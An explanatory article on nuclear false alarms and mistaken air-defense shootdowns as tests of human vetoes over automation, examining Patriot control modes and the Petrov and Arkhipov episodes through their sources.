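# Nuclear false alarms and mistaken air-defense shootdowns as tests of the human veto over automation

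## What is a human veto over an automated alarm or weapon?

A human veto is a person's power to stop an action that a machine, or another person, has proposed or begun. Armed forces depend on such vetoes especially in nuclear early warning, where satellites and radars watch for missile launches, and in air defense, where radars and computers pick out hostile aircraft and missiles for a crew to shoot down. Machines do most of the detecting and sorting in both settings because the objects move too fast, and are often too numerous, for people to follow unaided. Machines also make mistakes that can kill people who threatened nobody, so armed forces usually keep a person involved who can stop the action.

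People debating whether a human veto is a good enough safeguard usually cite the same four cases. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. In 1962 Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, according to the usual account. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British and an American warplane during the invasion of Iraq. People group these cases because they look like two successes and two failures of one safeguard, but the safeguard may not have been the same each time.

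### From sensor to decision

An alarm comes after several steps, which a household smoke alarm illustrates. A sensor detects particles in the air. A circuit compares the reading with a threshold to classify the air as smoky or clear, and a horn sounds if the result is smoky. Someone wakes up, sniffs, and assesses whether the house is on fire. That person, or whoever is in charge of the household, then decides whether everyone goes outside. The alarm measures only particles, so it cannot distinguish burning toast from burning curtains, but a person can by going to look.

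Military systems give each step its own equipment and often its own people. In Patriot, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a radar detects and identifies targets and sends the information to a computer control station, which manages the launch. The missile flies toward an intercept point that the computer calculated before firing, receives corrections by radio on the way, and tracks the target with its own radar at the end. A nuclear warning system uses different sensors, such as satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust. More importantly, the officer at the console usually has nothing to fire. His warning passes up a chain of superiors to leaders who could order a launch. A false report is most dangerous under a policy of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead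 lands.

Much of what outsiders know about Patriot crews comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for the US Army for more than 35 years. A table in his *Patriot Wars* (2017) divides an engagement into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. First, the radar detects and classifies an object while people add what they know from outside the system. The crew then works out whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when to use force) make it a valid target. Next comes the decision to fire, and then the missile's flight, during which the operator can still abort. An operator can therefore veto an engagement at any stage, with less time to do so at each one, by doubting the object's label, finding that the rules forbid a shot, withholding the order to fire or destroying the missile in the air.

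The steps before anyone looks at a screen deserve as much attention. If software has already labelled a contact as a missile, the operator decides whether to trust that label rather than judging afresh whether the contact is a missile or an airplane. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further. It proposes treating the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and times the strike as a weapon system in its own right.

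An air-defense crew's display shows tracks. A track is a radar contact that the system follows under a number and classifies by type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. A raw radar return is a featureless blip, so the classification relies largely on the object's speed, its height and the steepness of its path. These do not reveal who owns the object, so crews use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query and reply that marks an aircraft as friendly or civilian. The radar site or ship sends the query, and the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers automatically, returns a code. Some of these codes, or modes, are purely military. Another, which armed forces call Mode 3 and civil controllers call Mode A, serves both, and a further one returns the aircraft's altitude.

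A valid friendly IFF reply is a strong reason to hold fire, but the absence of a reply proves little. The aircraft may be an enemy, it may be a friend with a dead transponder, or the equipment that sends the query and reads the answer may have failed. Brookings leaves open both kinds of equipment failure for the British aircraft that Patriot destroyed in 2003. Hawley adds that the Army took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, far more cluttered air, where mistakes about what a track is, and whose it is, are considerably more likely.

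### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop does not act until a person authorises it, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it in time. Patriot's semi-automatic mode puts the operator in the loop, and its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop.

Suppose the smoke alarm also controls sprinklers. In one version, the water stays off until someone presses a button. In the other, it starts after thirty seconds unless someone presses a button to cancel. If everyone sleeps through the alarm, the house with the first version burns down in a real fire, and the house with the second floods even if the smoke came from burnt toast.

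| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's mode | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
| If the person does nothing | No shot | The system fires |
| What a veto takes | Withholding authorisation | Halting the engagement in time |
| What inattention risks | A real attack gets through | A harmless aircraft comes under fire |

Distraction, confusion or a dead phone line therefore counts as a refusal in the in-the-loop arrangement and as consent in the other. The in-the-loop arrangement looks safer for anyone who might be hit by mistake, but it can be too slow against missiles. Hawley, who argued for years against running Patriot automatically against ordinary aircraft, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly, and that operators who had to approve every shot in a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed.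 An army that chooses the automatic mode takes on some risk to its own aircraft in return for protection against missiles.

The terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" come mostly from academic and policy debate. The official US categories are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapon systems. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" most closely to operator-supervised. The Congressional Research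 Service uses "on the loop" in the same way and "out of the loop" for full autonomy.

American policy does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the policy's 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase did not appear in it. The Defense Department's directive instead requires that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that has no agreed definition, according to Just Security. The directive's categories may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days.

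Under the Department of Defense definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may use software to find, track, identify and rank targets, bring them to the operator's attention and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. The human in the loop therefore need only choose from a list that software has drawn up. Whether the operator thinks about that choice depends on training and available time, and the "semi-autonomous" label guarantees neither. In Hawley's experience, officials considered a requirement for "positive human control" met when there was little more than a warm body at the console. He considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

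The definition also requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". On a plain reading, a stop button that nobody could reach before the missile hits would not satisfy this, so an on-the-loop veto exists only where a person has enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act. The person also needs points in the process at which to intervene. Hawley calls these decision leverage points and found few of them in Patriot's automatic mode, which he describes as mostly all-or-none.

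A weapon's capabilities do not determine which arrangement its crew works under. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, which is a human in the loop. Patriot has a mode switch for choosing between the two arrangements. Working out who held what veto in an incident therefore requires knowing how the crew was running the system at that minute. Accounts of real incidents are often vague or contradictory on this point.

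### Four ways to answer an alarm

When an alarm sounds, the person can act on it or reject it, and the alarm can be true or false. There are therefore four possible outcomes, as with a smoke alarm.

| | The house is on fire | It was only toast |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes outside | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance |
| Everyone stays in bed | Wrong refusal | Correct refusal |

Ignoring a real fire alarm at home can kill people, while responding to a false one means a few minutes outside in the cold. Sensible households therefore go outside every time, and staying in bed is a bad decision even if the alarm turns out to be false. That rule does not carry over to weapons. An air-defense crew that acts on a false alarm may kill a friendly pilot or a planeload of passengers, and a crew that dismisses a true one may lose its own battery or the city behind it. At the top of a nuclear chain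 of command, acting on a false alarm could start a war.

The outcomes are named for how the decision turned out, regardless of how well the person reasoned. Someone who ignores a false alarm out of laziness has made a correct refusal, and someone who checks every available source and is still fooled has made a wrong acceptance. A single result is therefore weak evidence of how good a person's method was, whether that person was praised or blamed for the decision.

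Acceptance also has different consequences at different posts. A Patriot crew's acceptance leads to a missile launch, while a warning officer who accepts an alarm passes a report upward, where someone else may still reject it. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. If an officer accepts a false nuclear warning and a general then rejects it, the officer has wrongly accepted it, but no unintended engagement follows.

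The table leaves out alarms that fail to sound. A person who smells smoke at night but goes back to sleep because the alarm is silent has refused nothing, yet has still let the machine decide. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking other evidence, so it includes this error as well as the more familiar one of following a false alarm. Hawley uses "automation misuse" to mean unwarranted trust in a system and over-reliance on it.

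Both terms imply that the person could have done better. A person who follows a wrong alarm has made a mistake but shown no bias if no other evidence was available or there was no time to look at it. Patriot's destruction of the American F/A-18 in 2003 shows how hard this distinction can be to apply. Brookings, relying on a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, describes an operator who approved the system's recommendation to fire without independently examining the information, which is close to a textbook case of automation bias. In Hawley's account, a superior ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the system then fired by itself. If Hawley is right, nobody approved the launch, so automation bias could not have affected the approval.

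### Three questions for each case

**What was vetoed?** A person can reject a machine's warning, stop a shot that a machine has proposed or begun, or refuse another person's order. All of these are human vetoes, but only the first two involve overruling automation. An officer who argues a frightened captain out of an attack has overruled a colleague. On the Vincennes, in contrast, the ship's radar showed the airliner climbing, and the crew would have done better to believe the equipment on that point.

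The importance of a refusal depends on what would have happened without it. A refusal matters much more if the next step was a launch than if two more officers and a second kind of sensor had to agree first. Blaming an operator for not refusing likewise assumes that he was able to refuse and that his refusal would have arrived in time. Nobody can rerun these events, so the answers are only more or less probable. They rest partly on what the procedures required and partly on what the people involved remembered years later.

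The argument for a human veto depends heavily on the person having information the machine lacks. Hawley argues for keeping operators because algorithms handle ambiguous situations badly, which leaves those cases to people, if they have the time and expertise. The extra information might be a report from another sensor, a flight schedule, a known equipment fault, or a sense that an attack makes no political sense that week. Sometimes the operator has only the screen to go on. They can still refuse, and may be right to, but they are then betting on how often the screen is wrong. The system's designers could have made that bet in advance by setting a higher threshold for the alarm.

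## What did Stanislav Petrov decide in September 1983, and how much depended on it?

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a secret station south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the station's computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov vetoed the computer's warning by telling his superiors, correctly, that it was false. Whether he prevented a war depends on what the officers and politicians above him would have done if he had confirmed it.

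### The night at Serpukhov-15

*The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2010), a history of the end of the Cold War arms race, gives the fullest account of the night and relies heavily on Petrov's recollections. Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and more of an engineer than a soldier. He usually worked at a desk in a nearby building, tracking down software faults, and took a shift in the commander's chair only twice a month to keep up with the system. That night he sat behind a window above the main floor, where about a dozen specialists watched their consoles.

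The satellites, called Oko ("eye"), watched for launches in infrared. An American missile took about 35 minutes to reach the Soviet Union, and ground radars cannot detect anything below the horizon. Hoffman estimates that radars alone might have given seven to ten minutes' warning and that satellites added ten or twelve more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives higher figures of up to 15 minutes with radar and perhaps 30 with satellites.

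The satellites sent raw data to the ground, where a supercomputer compared each bright spot with the known characteristics of a rocket flare and discarded those that did not match. A satellite usually produced fifteen or twenty such spots. That night satellite No. 5 was producing more than thirty, and Petrov attributed the excess to its unusual sensitivity.

At 12:15 a.m. a siren sounded, a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH", and a light came on at an American missile base on the wall map. The display rated the report's reliability "high" according to Hoffman's book, and "highest" according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which draws on a late interview. Petrov ordered his crew to check the satellite and the computer, which would take ten minutes. Other specialists in a darkened room watched the dim picture from the satellite's optical telescope and saw no missile. Without waiting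 for the full check, Petrov phoned the duty officer at the higher command post and said, "I am reporting to you: this is a false alarm," and the officer did not ask him why.

Petrov was still on the line when the system reported a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth. The panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK", and the system automatically alerted higher headquarters. Petrov repeated that the alarm was false. He estimated in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999) that less than five minutes had passed since the siren.

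In Hoffman's account, Petrov rejected the computer's warnings twice, and the first was of a single missile. Retellings usually describe him rejecting a report of five. Petrov also told the Post that a single launch report did not normally go straight to the General Staff, the Soviet military high command, but that a rapid series of reports went there automatically. By that description, he was in the loop for the first report but on the loop for the rest, because the alert about the salvo went up whatever he did and he could only send a correction afterward.

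### How sunlight could look like five missiles

Infrared sensors pick up reflected sunlight as well as rocket exhaust, and Forden and colleagues explain how Oko's designers tried to keep the sunlight out. Each satellite followed an elongated orbit whose highest point was about 32,000 km above northern Europe. From there its sensor viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, along the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space.

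The designers also appear to have fitted a filter that admitted only a narrow band of infrared, at a wavelength of either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometers. Hot water vapor and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust radiate strongly in these bands, while the same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb this light. Sunlight reflected off low clouds passes through this air on the way down and again on the way up, and a grazing path makes the second trip very long, so little of the light reaches the satellite. The air also hides a real missile until it has climbed at least 10 km, which delays detection.

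On 26 September the precautions failed, probably because several things coincided. The satellite on watch had just reached the top of its orbit, and the day was ending at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field. When the alarm sounded, Malmstrom lay directly between the satellite and the sun, so sunlight was skimming over the missile field toward the sensor.

Any high-altitude clouds over Malmstrom would have been above most of the absorbing air, so the sunlight they reflected would have reached the satellite with much less loss than usual. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors and sent many times more light toward the satellite. The sensor then recorded a bright infrared source at the edge of the Earth above a missile base, and the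 computer classified it as a launch. Other clouds then reflected sunlight in the same way, and the computer counted four more launches.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess, based on the geometry of the orbit without proof that the clouds were there. Later events fit it fairly well. The following year, the Soviet Union seems to have begun keeping another type of satellite over the Atlantic, which viewed the same missile fields from a different angle and would not have caught the same glare. The Post reports that programmers rewrote the software that should have filtered out the reflections. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that a Soviet commission blamed the way the software had processed the signal in difficult lighting. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also co-wrote the cloud analysis. The military had accepted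 Oko for service only in December 1982, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that the alignment may never have occurred since then.

On this explanation, a single fault produced all five reported launches. The software raised its warning from a launch to an attack as the count rose, but five reflections from the same stretch of sky are hardly better evidence than one. Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checking. If all of those checks used data from one satellite, they could show only that the target looked like a rocket plume to that satellite, as the reflections did. A high reliability rating could not rule out an error that the designers had not foreseen.

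### Why Petrov disbelieved the computer

Over the years Petrov gave several reasons for his decision, some much better than others. Most often he said that there were too few missiles. He had been trained to expect a nuclear war to begin with a massive strike, and he told the Post that people "don't start it with only five missiles". When the system had reported only one missile, he had also thought an accidental or unauthorised launch unlikely, because he knew that American missiles had locks and that no one person could fire them.

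This reason drew on what an attacker would be trying to achieve, which the software did not take into account. It also suited the equipment. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), Podvig judges that the system could detect a massive attack but that nobody should rely on it to detect individual launches. But according to Hoffman, Soviet leaders most feared a sudden strike that would kill them before they could leave the Kremlin, and that might not take many warheads. Missiles from Montana would have been an unlikely choice for such a strike, because they would have taken half an hour to arrive.

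Petrov, who had worked on the system since the 1970s, also distrusted it and called it "raw". His superiors had told the staff to overlook its shortcomings because the country needed it quickly. Only seven of the first thirteen satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than a hundred days, though such breakdowns are a different kind of failure from false alarms. According to Hoffman, the panel had never announced a launch in this way before, so Petrov had no experience of how often such an announcement was wrong.

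Petrov also mentioned that the ground radars showed no sign of an attack, but this was almost worthless as evidence when he made his decision. If missiles had left Montana at 12:15 and needed 35 minutes to arrive, the radars would have picked them up between roughly 12:35 and 12:43, depending on the estimate of radar warning time. Petrov had made up his mind by 12:20, and in Hoffman's account, he knew it was probably too early for the radars to detect anything.

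The telescope was more useful because it was a different instrument, though on the same satellite, and by 12:20 a real missile could have shown up in it. Podvig also writes that Petrov reported a false alarm after the visual check had failed to confirm a launch. But the picture was dim and the operators were looking toward a blurry twilight zone, so they could have missed something. Petrov told the BBC that the protocol required him to decide on the computer's output and that the human observers were only a support service. If that is right, he went against his instructions by giving their evidence more weight than the computer's.

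In the same interview, Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and said he was never sure. By Hoffman's account, he expressed no such doubt on the phone. His superiors heard a definite judgment from the officer who knew the system best, but it was closer to a hunch with some support.

### What rests on Petrov's word

Almost every detail of the scene in the control room comes from Petrov, who kept silent for ten years and then told the story many times, and the versions differ. Hoffman puts about a dozen specialists on the floor, while the Sun Journal describes 80 technicians and 40 officers jumping to their feet. Hoffman says the shift began on the evening of 26 September, which would put the alarm on the 27th. The Post reports that Petrov was neither punished nor rewarded, while the BBC reports that he was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. The BBC article also says that he decided not to report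 the alarm to his superiors and, further down, that he phoned army headquarters to report a malfunction.

These are ordinary slips of memory and reporting, and they cast little doubt on the core of the story. Podvig doubts that Petrov saved the world but accepts his account of the night.

There is little evidence to check Petrov's account against. Podvig describes documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent, and most of what outsiders know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. For 1983, the main source besides Petrov is an article that Yu. V. Votintsev published in a Russian military history journal in 1993. Podvig cites it for the commission that reported to the minister of defense and for the commission's finding about the software. One semi-official history places the episode in July 1983, probably by mistake.

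The National Security Archive (2018) published documents from the period, some from KGB files in Ukraine, in which senior Soviet figures worried that the West might strike first under cover of a military exercise. One is a speech in which Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief who led the country by 1983, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. These fears make it easier to believe that a confirmed alarm would have frightened the people who received it.

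It is uncertain how far the alarm travelled. Podvig, relying on Petrov's testimony and accounts of how the system worked, thinks it passed automatically through the whole chain to the General Staff. In 2000, writing with Forden and Postol, he had called this only possible. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the website GlobalSecurity, the satellite data reached the warning system's command post, but no false warning went out from there. The list cites no source for this, so it is weak evidence against Petrov's recollection. If it is correct, though, someone between Petrov and the General Staff stopped the alarm, perhaps because of his phone call.

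### Would the Soviet Union have launched?

In popular accounts, Petrov was the last barrier to a Soviet nuclear strike. The BBC article says Soviet protocol was to answer the computer's report with nuclear missiles, and it calls retaliation "almost certain". An essay on History News Network says Petrov stopped the missile-attack message before it could go up the chain of command.

Podvig disputes both parts of this. The message went up without Petrov's permission, and three levels of command above him had the job of assessing it. More importantly, he argues, the Soviet Union did not have a policy of launch on warning. He reconstructs the procedure as follows:

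1. Serpukhov-15 passed an alarm to the command post of the early-warning army. That post passed it, with an assessment, to the main command center of the Air Defense Forces, which informed the General Staff.
2. If the General Staff's command center judged the alarm valid, its duty officer set up a conference call among the country's leaders. These probably included the General Secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
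3. If the leaders agreed, they sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime the launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command removed that block but did not launch anything.
4. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, which would normally mean nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. With that proof, the leaders could order a launch. They could also decide not to.

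If everyone had followed this procedure in 1983, a confirmed alarm would have led at most to a preliminary command, because no warheads were coming and the explosions would never have happened.

The policy had its origins in the late 1960s, when a government commission considered launch on warning and rejected it in favor of riding out an attack and then retaliating. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so the Soviet Union could wait and still retaliate. It also had no radars close to the United States, so launching early would have meant trusting the satellites alone. By the early 1980s the Soviet military was moving to what Podvig calls launch from under attack, which meant firing the surviving missiles while enemy warheads were still arriving, but this too was supposed to begin only after the first explosions.

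Podvig concludes that officers at the General Staff would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false even without Petrov. They knew that the warning system was unreliable. According to Podvig, alarms reached them with some regularity, and two false ones in the late 1970s did not set off the retaliation procedure. He finds no evidence that they considered acting on the 1983 alarm.

A similar alarm could be more dangerous now. Russia's published 2020 doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if there is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig warns that the wording may be partly meant to keep adversaries guessing, and that Russia may still prefer to wait. If Russia does not wait, much more depends on the people who judge whether the data are reliable than depended on Petrov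 under the procedure above.

### How firm is the case against the popular version?

Podvig's reconstruction of the rules is persuasive, although some of the evidence for them is thin. It is less conclusive about what frightened people would have done under those rules.

The three levels above Petrov could not check his report independently, because for the first twenty minutes or so nearly all the evidence came from one satellite. Officers there could have considered politics or how often the system failed. But if Petrov, who helped to maintain its software, had reported that the launches were real, it is hard to see what evidence his superiors could have used to overrule him. Radar, which works on a different physical principle, could not test the warning until the missiles should have risen above its horizon. By about 12:43 at the latest, empty radar screens would have revealed the error.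 A catastrophe therefore required the leaders to act on the satellite warning alone before then, or to disbelieve the radars afterward.

Podvig grants that a launch on warning was technically possible, though extremely risky, but he has described Soviet policy differently in the past. *The operational status of the Russian space-based early warning system* (Podvig, 1994) called the satellites vital for a launch-on-warning capability that was an important part of both countries' deterrence. Some of the conflict may come from translation, since the Russian text used the term *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, which Podvig has since translated as "launch under attack". Still, the three authors wrote in 2000 that it was unclear what launch authority arrangements were in place in 1983. According to the Post, the "nuclear suitcase", the portable terminal that lets a leader take part in the decision remotely,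 was still under development that year. In Podvig's sequence, the leaders send the preliminary command from such terminals, so parts of it may describe a slightly later system.

Some testimony suggests that Soviet commanders were less willing to wait than the policy required. *Dangerously Straining the System* (Maloney, 2015) cites a 2005 interview in which Matvei Burlakov, a former commander of Soviet forces in Germany, claimed that the plan in the 1980s was to strike first as soon as tensions rose in a crisis. Burlakov was speaking some twenty years later, his command did not run the intercontinental missiles, and he was describing a first strike in a crisis rather than a response to an alarm on an ordinary night. His remark is a reason to doubt that every general would have waited for explosions, but it is weak evidence about what the General Staff would have done on 26 September.

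Even a preliminary command would have carried some risk. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing one was not especially high, because it was not a launch order. Once sent, however, it authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if that post established that nuclear explosions had occurred and that it had lost contact with the leadership. A launch would have required several more mistakes, but the forces would have been a few steps closer to war for no reason, in a year when each side already suspected the other.

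Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the alarm. Petrov did not know either when he decided. This uncertainty weakens both the popular story and Podvig's stronger statements. He has called it certain that someone further up would have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he more accurately called it likely.

On the available evidence, Petrov probably did not prevent a war by himself. He reduced an already small danger by sending a correct assessment early, when his superiors had little else to go on. How small the danger was depends mostly on whether Andropov and his generals would have waited another twenty minutes or so. Petrov thought that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on as real, and he told the BBC "they were lucky it was me on shift".

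### Which records could settle it

The most useful record would be the duty log of the General Staff's central command post for the first hour of the alarm. It should show whether the alert arrived, how the officers there classified it before and after Petrov's calls, and whether anyone contacted Andropov. The commission's report to the defense minister would probably contain the satellite data and a timeline, which historians could use to test the cloud explanation. The written launch procedures in force in September 1983 would show whether the preliminary command worked as Podvig describes and whether any rule allowed a launch before the first explosion.

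If these papers survive, the Russian Defense Ministry most likely holds them. The Post reported in 1999 that the authorities still considered the official account secret. Sources outside Russia are more useful for understanding the policy than the night itself. They include the Ukrainian KGB files and the Kataev archive, which Podvig has used and which contains Soviet papers on missile forces. For *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) interviewed former Soviet officials about how they made strategic decisions, when their memories were fresher.

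The logbook at Serpukhov-15 is probably the least helpful source, because Petrov did not write everything down. When investigators asked why, he replied that he had a phone in one hand and the intercom in the other.

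## What did Vasily Arkhipov stop aboard the submarine B-59 in 1962?

Vasily Arkhipov was the senior officer aboard B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine carrying one nuclear torpedo. American warships hunted it in the Sargasso Sea on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. In the account with better evidence, the captain mistook warning fire for an attack, ordered a dive and readied torpedoes, and Arkhipov called him back. In the popular story, two officers wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo and Arkhipov refused his consent. Unlike Petrov, who overruled a computer, Arkhipov overruled a colleague in both accounts.

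### The hunt

B-59 was one of four submarines that left the Soviet Arctic for Cuba on the night of 1 October. *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis") (Komarov, 2022), a Russian history that compares the crews' memories with American ships' logs, describes an awkward command arrangement. The navy had given Valentin Savitsky command of the submarine just before departure, so he and the crew barely knew each other. Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, had known Savitsky for years and held the same rank, but was senior to him on this voyage.

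A diesel submarine must come up for air to run its engines and recharge its batteries, and American aircraft kept B-59 from staying up for long. A patrol plane confirmed its position on the afternoon of 26 October. By 16:40 the next day, three destroyers were following it by sonar. At 16:59 one of them, USS Beale, dropped five practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. By Komarov's count, the three ships dropped at least fifteen.

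The United States had described the signal to the Soviet Foreign Ministry in a notice of 24 October, but the submarine commanders told the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, that they never received it. According to Peace News, a British magazine, the message did reach B-59. Komarov notes that the submarine eventually surfaced on the easterly course the notice prescribed, which suggests that someone aboard had read it, though he allows that this may be coincidence. Even a crew that knew about the signal could have mistaken it for an attack. John Peterson, who served on the Beale, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the submarine's crew.

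By then the batteries were almost flat. Crew members recalled temperatures of 45–50°C in most compartments, dangerous levels of carbon dioxide, and men fainting at their posts. B-59 surfaced in the dark, at 20:24 or about 20:50 depending on the log entry.

### The order below deck

The famous version comes from Vadim Orlov, a lieutenant who led the radio-intercept team. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes an explosion stronger than the others while the boat was still submerged. Savitsky, who had been unable to contact Moscow, became furious and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there", he shouted. He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

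Orlov does not describe a vote, a refusal or even an argument. Later writers added these. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Arkhipov & the submarine B-59's missile*, two senior officers want to launch, but Arkhipov refuses and then persuades Savitsky by explaining that the charges are signals. Arkhipov may well have helped to calm the captain, but Orlov gives most of the credit to Savitsky's self-control.

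Other submariners have questioned whether Orlov could have heard any of this. Nikolai Shumkov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said a junior intelligence officer could not have been standing nearby during such a conversation. Shumkov was not aboard B-59, and the commanders had kept the episode quiet for decades, so his denial carries limited weight.

Anatoly Leonenko, who was in charge of B-59's torpedoes, remembered a less dramatic order before the boat surfaced. In the passage that Komarov reprints, he says Savitsky sent him to prepare the stern tubes, which held ordinary homing torpedoes for self-defense. Peace News, summarising Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, reports instead that Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, a navigation officer, both confirmed an order to ready the nuclear torpedo at this stage. The two versions of Leonenko's testimony are hard to reconcile. Savitsky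 may have given two orders, or Orlov may have heard about the first and later remembered it as nuclear.

Mikhailov's support is also weaker than it looks. His description of the flat batteries, emergency lighting, heat and fainting sailors, published in 2012, matches Orlov's 2002 description almost phrase for phrase. One man probably borrowed from the other, or both used the same text, so they are not fully independent witnesses.

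### The order on the conning tower

The second moment came a few minutes after the boat surfaced. Savitsky, Arkhipov and a signaller climbed to the bridge at the top of the conning tower, and American aircraft flew low over them with searchlights on. Leonenko, in the control room below, recalled gunfire so loud that people could not hear each other. Savitsky shouted for an urgent dive and for the crew to ready torpedo tube 1, which held the nuclear torpedo, and tube 2.

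The signaller then got stuck in the hatch with his lamp, which delayed Savitsky because the captain goes down last. Arkhipov noticed that one of the American ships was signalling by light and cancelled the dive. The crew replied that the submarine belonged to the Soviet Union and told the Americans to stop their provocations. Some time later the firing and the flights ended.

Ryurik Ketov told much the same story in a 2012 interview with the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarises. He added that Savitsky believed war had begun and that nobody passed Savitsky's order to the officer in charge of the torpedo. But Ketov commanded a different submarine, B-4, so he was repeating what he had heard. In the Peace News summary of Plokhy, Savitsky had already reached the control room, and Arkhipov had to shout down to stop the preparations. The order came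 closer to being carried out in that version than in Ketov's.

Some American testimony supports the lamp signal. Gary Slaughter, an officer on the destroyer USS Cony, recalled that a Navy plane had dropped incendiary devices to trigger its camera, and that his captain then had him signal an apology to the submarine. Komarov distrusts this story, partly because he finds it too kind to the Americans. The Beale's log records illumination and photography flights beginning at 20:52, whereas Arkhipov spoke of more than 300 shells. If the flashes were photographic, that would help explain how a dazzled captain could mistake them for an attack, but not the gunfire that Leonenko heard.

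Arkhipov was the only person on the bridge who described the scene in public. His *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov 1997) does not mention his own part in it. He said that the searchlights came on one to three seconds before the firing and left the captain, Savitsky, too shocked to give any order. Once Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov added that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive by instinct, and once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or beside it.

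The Archive reads this as implicit confirmation of the story, which is reasonable because the hypothetical dive closely resembles the order Leonenko remembered hearing. Taken literally, though, Arkhipov's account contradicts Leonenko's, since a man too shocked to speak cannot have ordered a dive. Arkhipov was also responding to a 1995 newspaper article based on Orlov's account. He called the article vile and considered it part of a campaign against the Soviet armed forces. He had a motive to protect the navy's reputation, and perhaps Savitsky's.

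| Witness | Where he was when the boat surfaced | What he could know at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Savitsky | On the bridge | All of it, but he left no memoir |
| Arkhipov | On the bridge | What Savitsky and the aircraft did |
| Leonenko | In the control room | The noise and any order shouted down |
| Orlov | Aboard; he said he was on the bridge, which Komarov doubts | Conditions during the hunt, and possibly the order below deck |
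| Mikhailov | Aboard, but not present at the exchange | Conditions during the hunt |
| Ketov | On another submarine | Nothing about that night on B-59 |
| Slaughter | On USS Cony | The flashes and the lamp signals |

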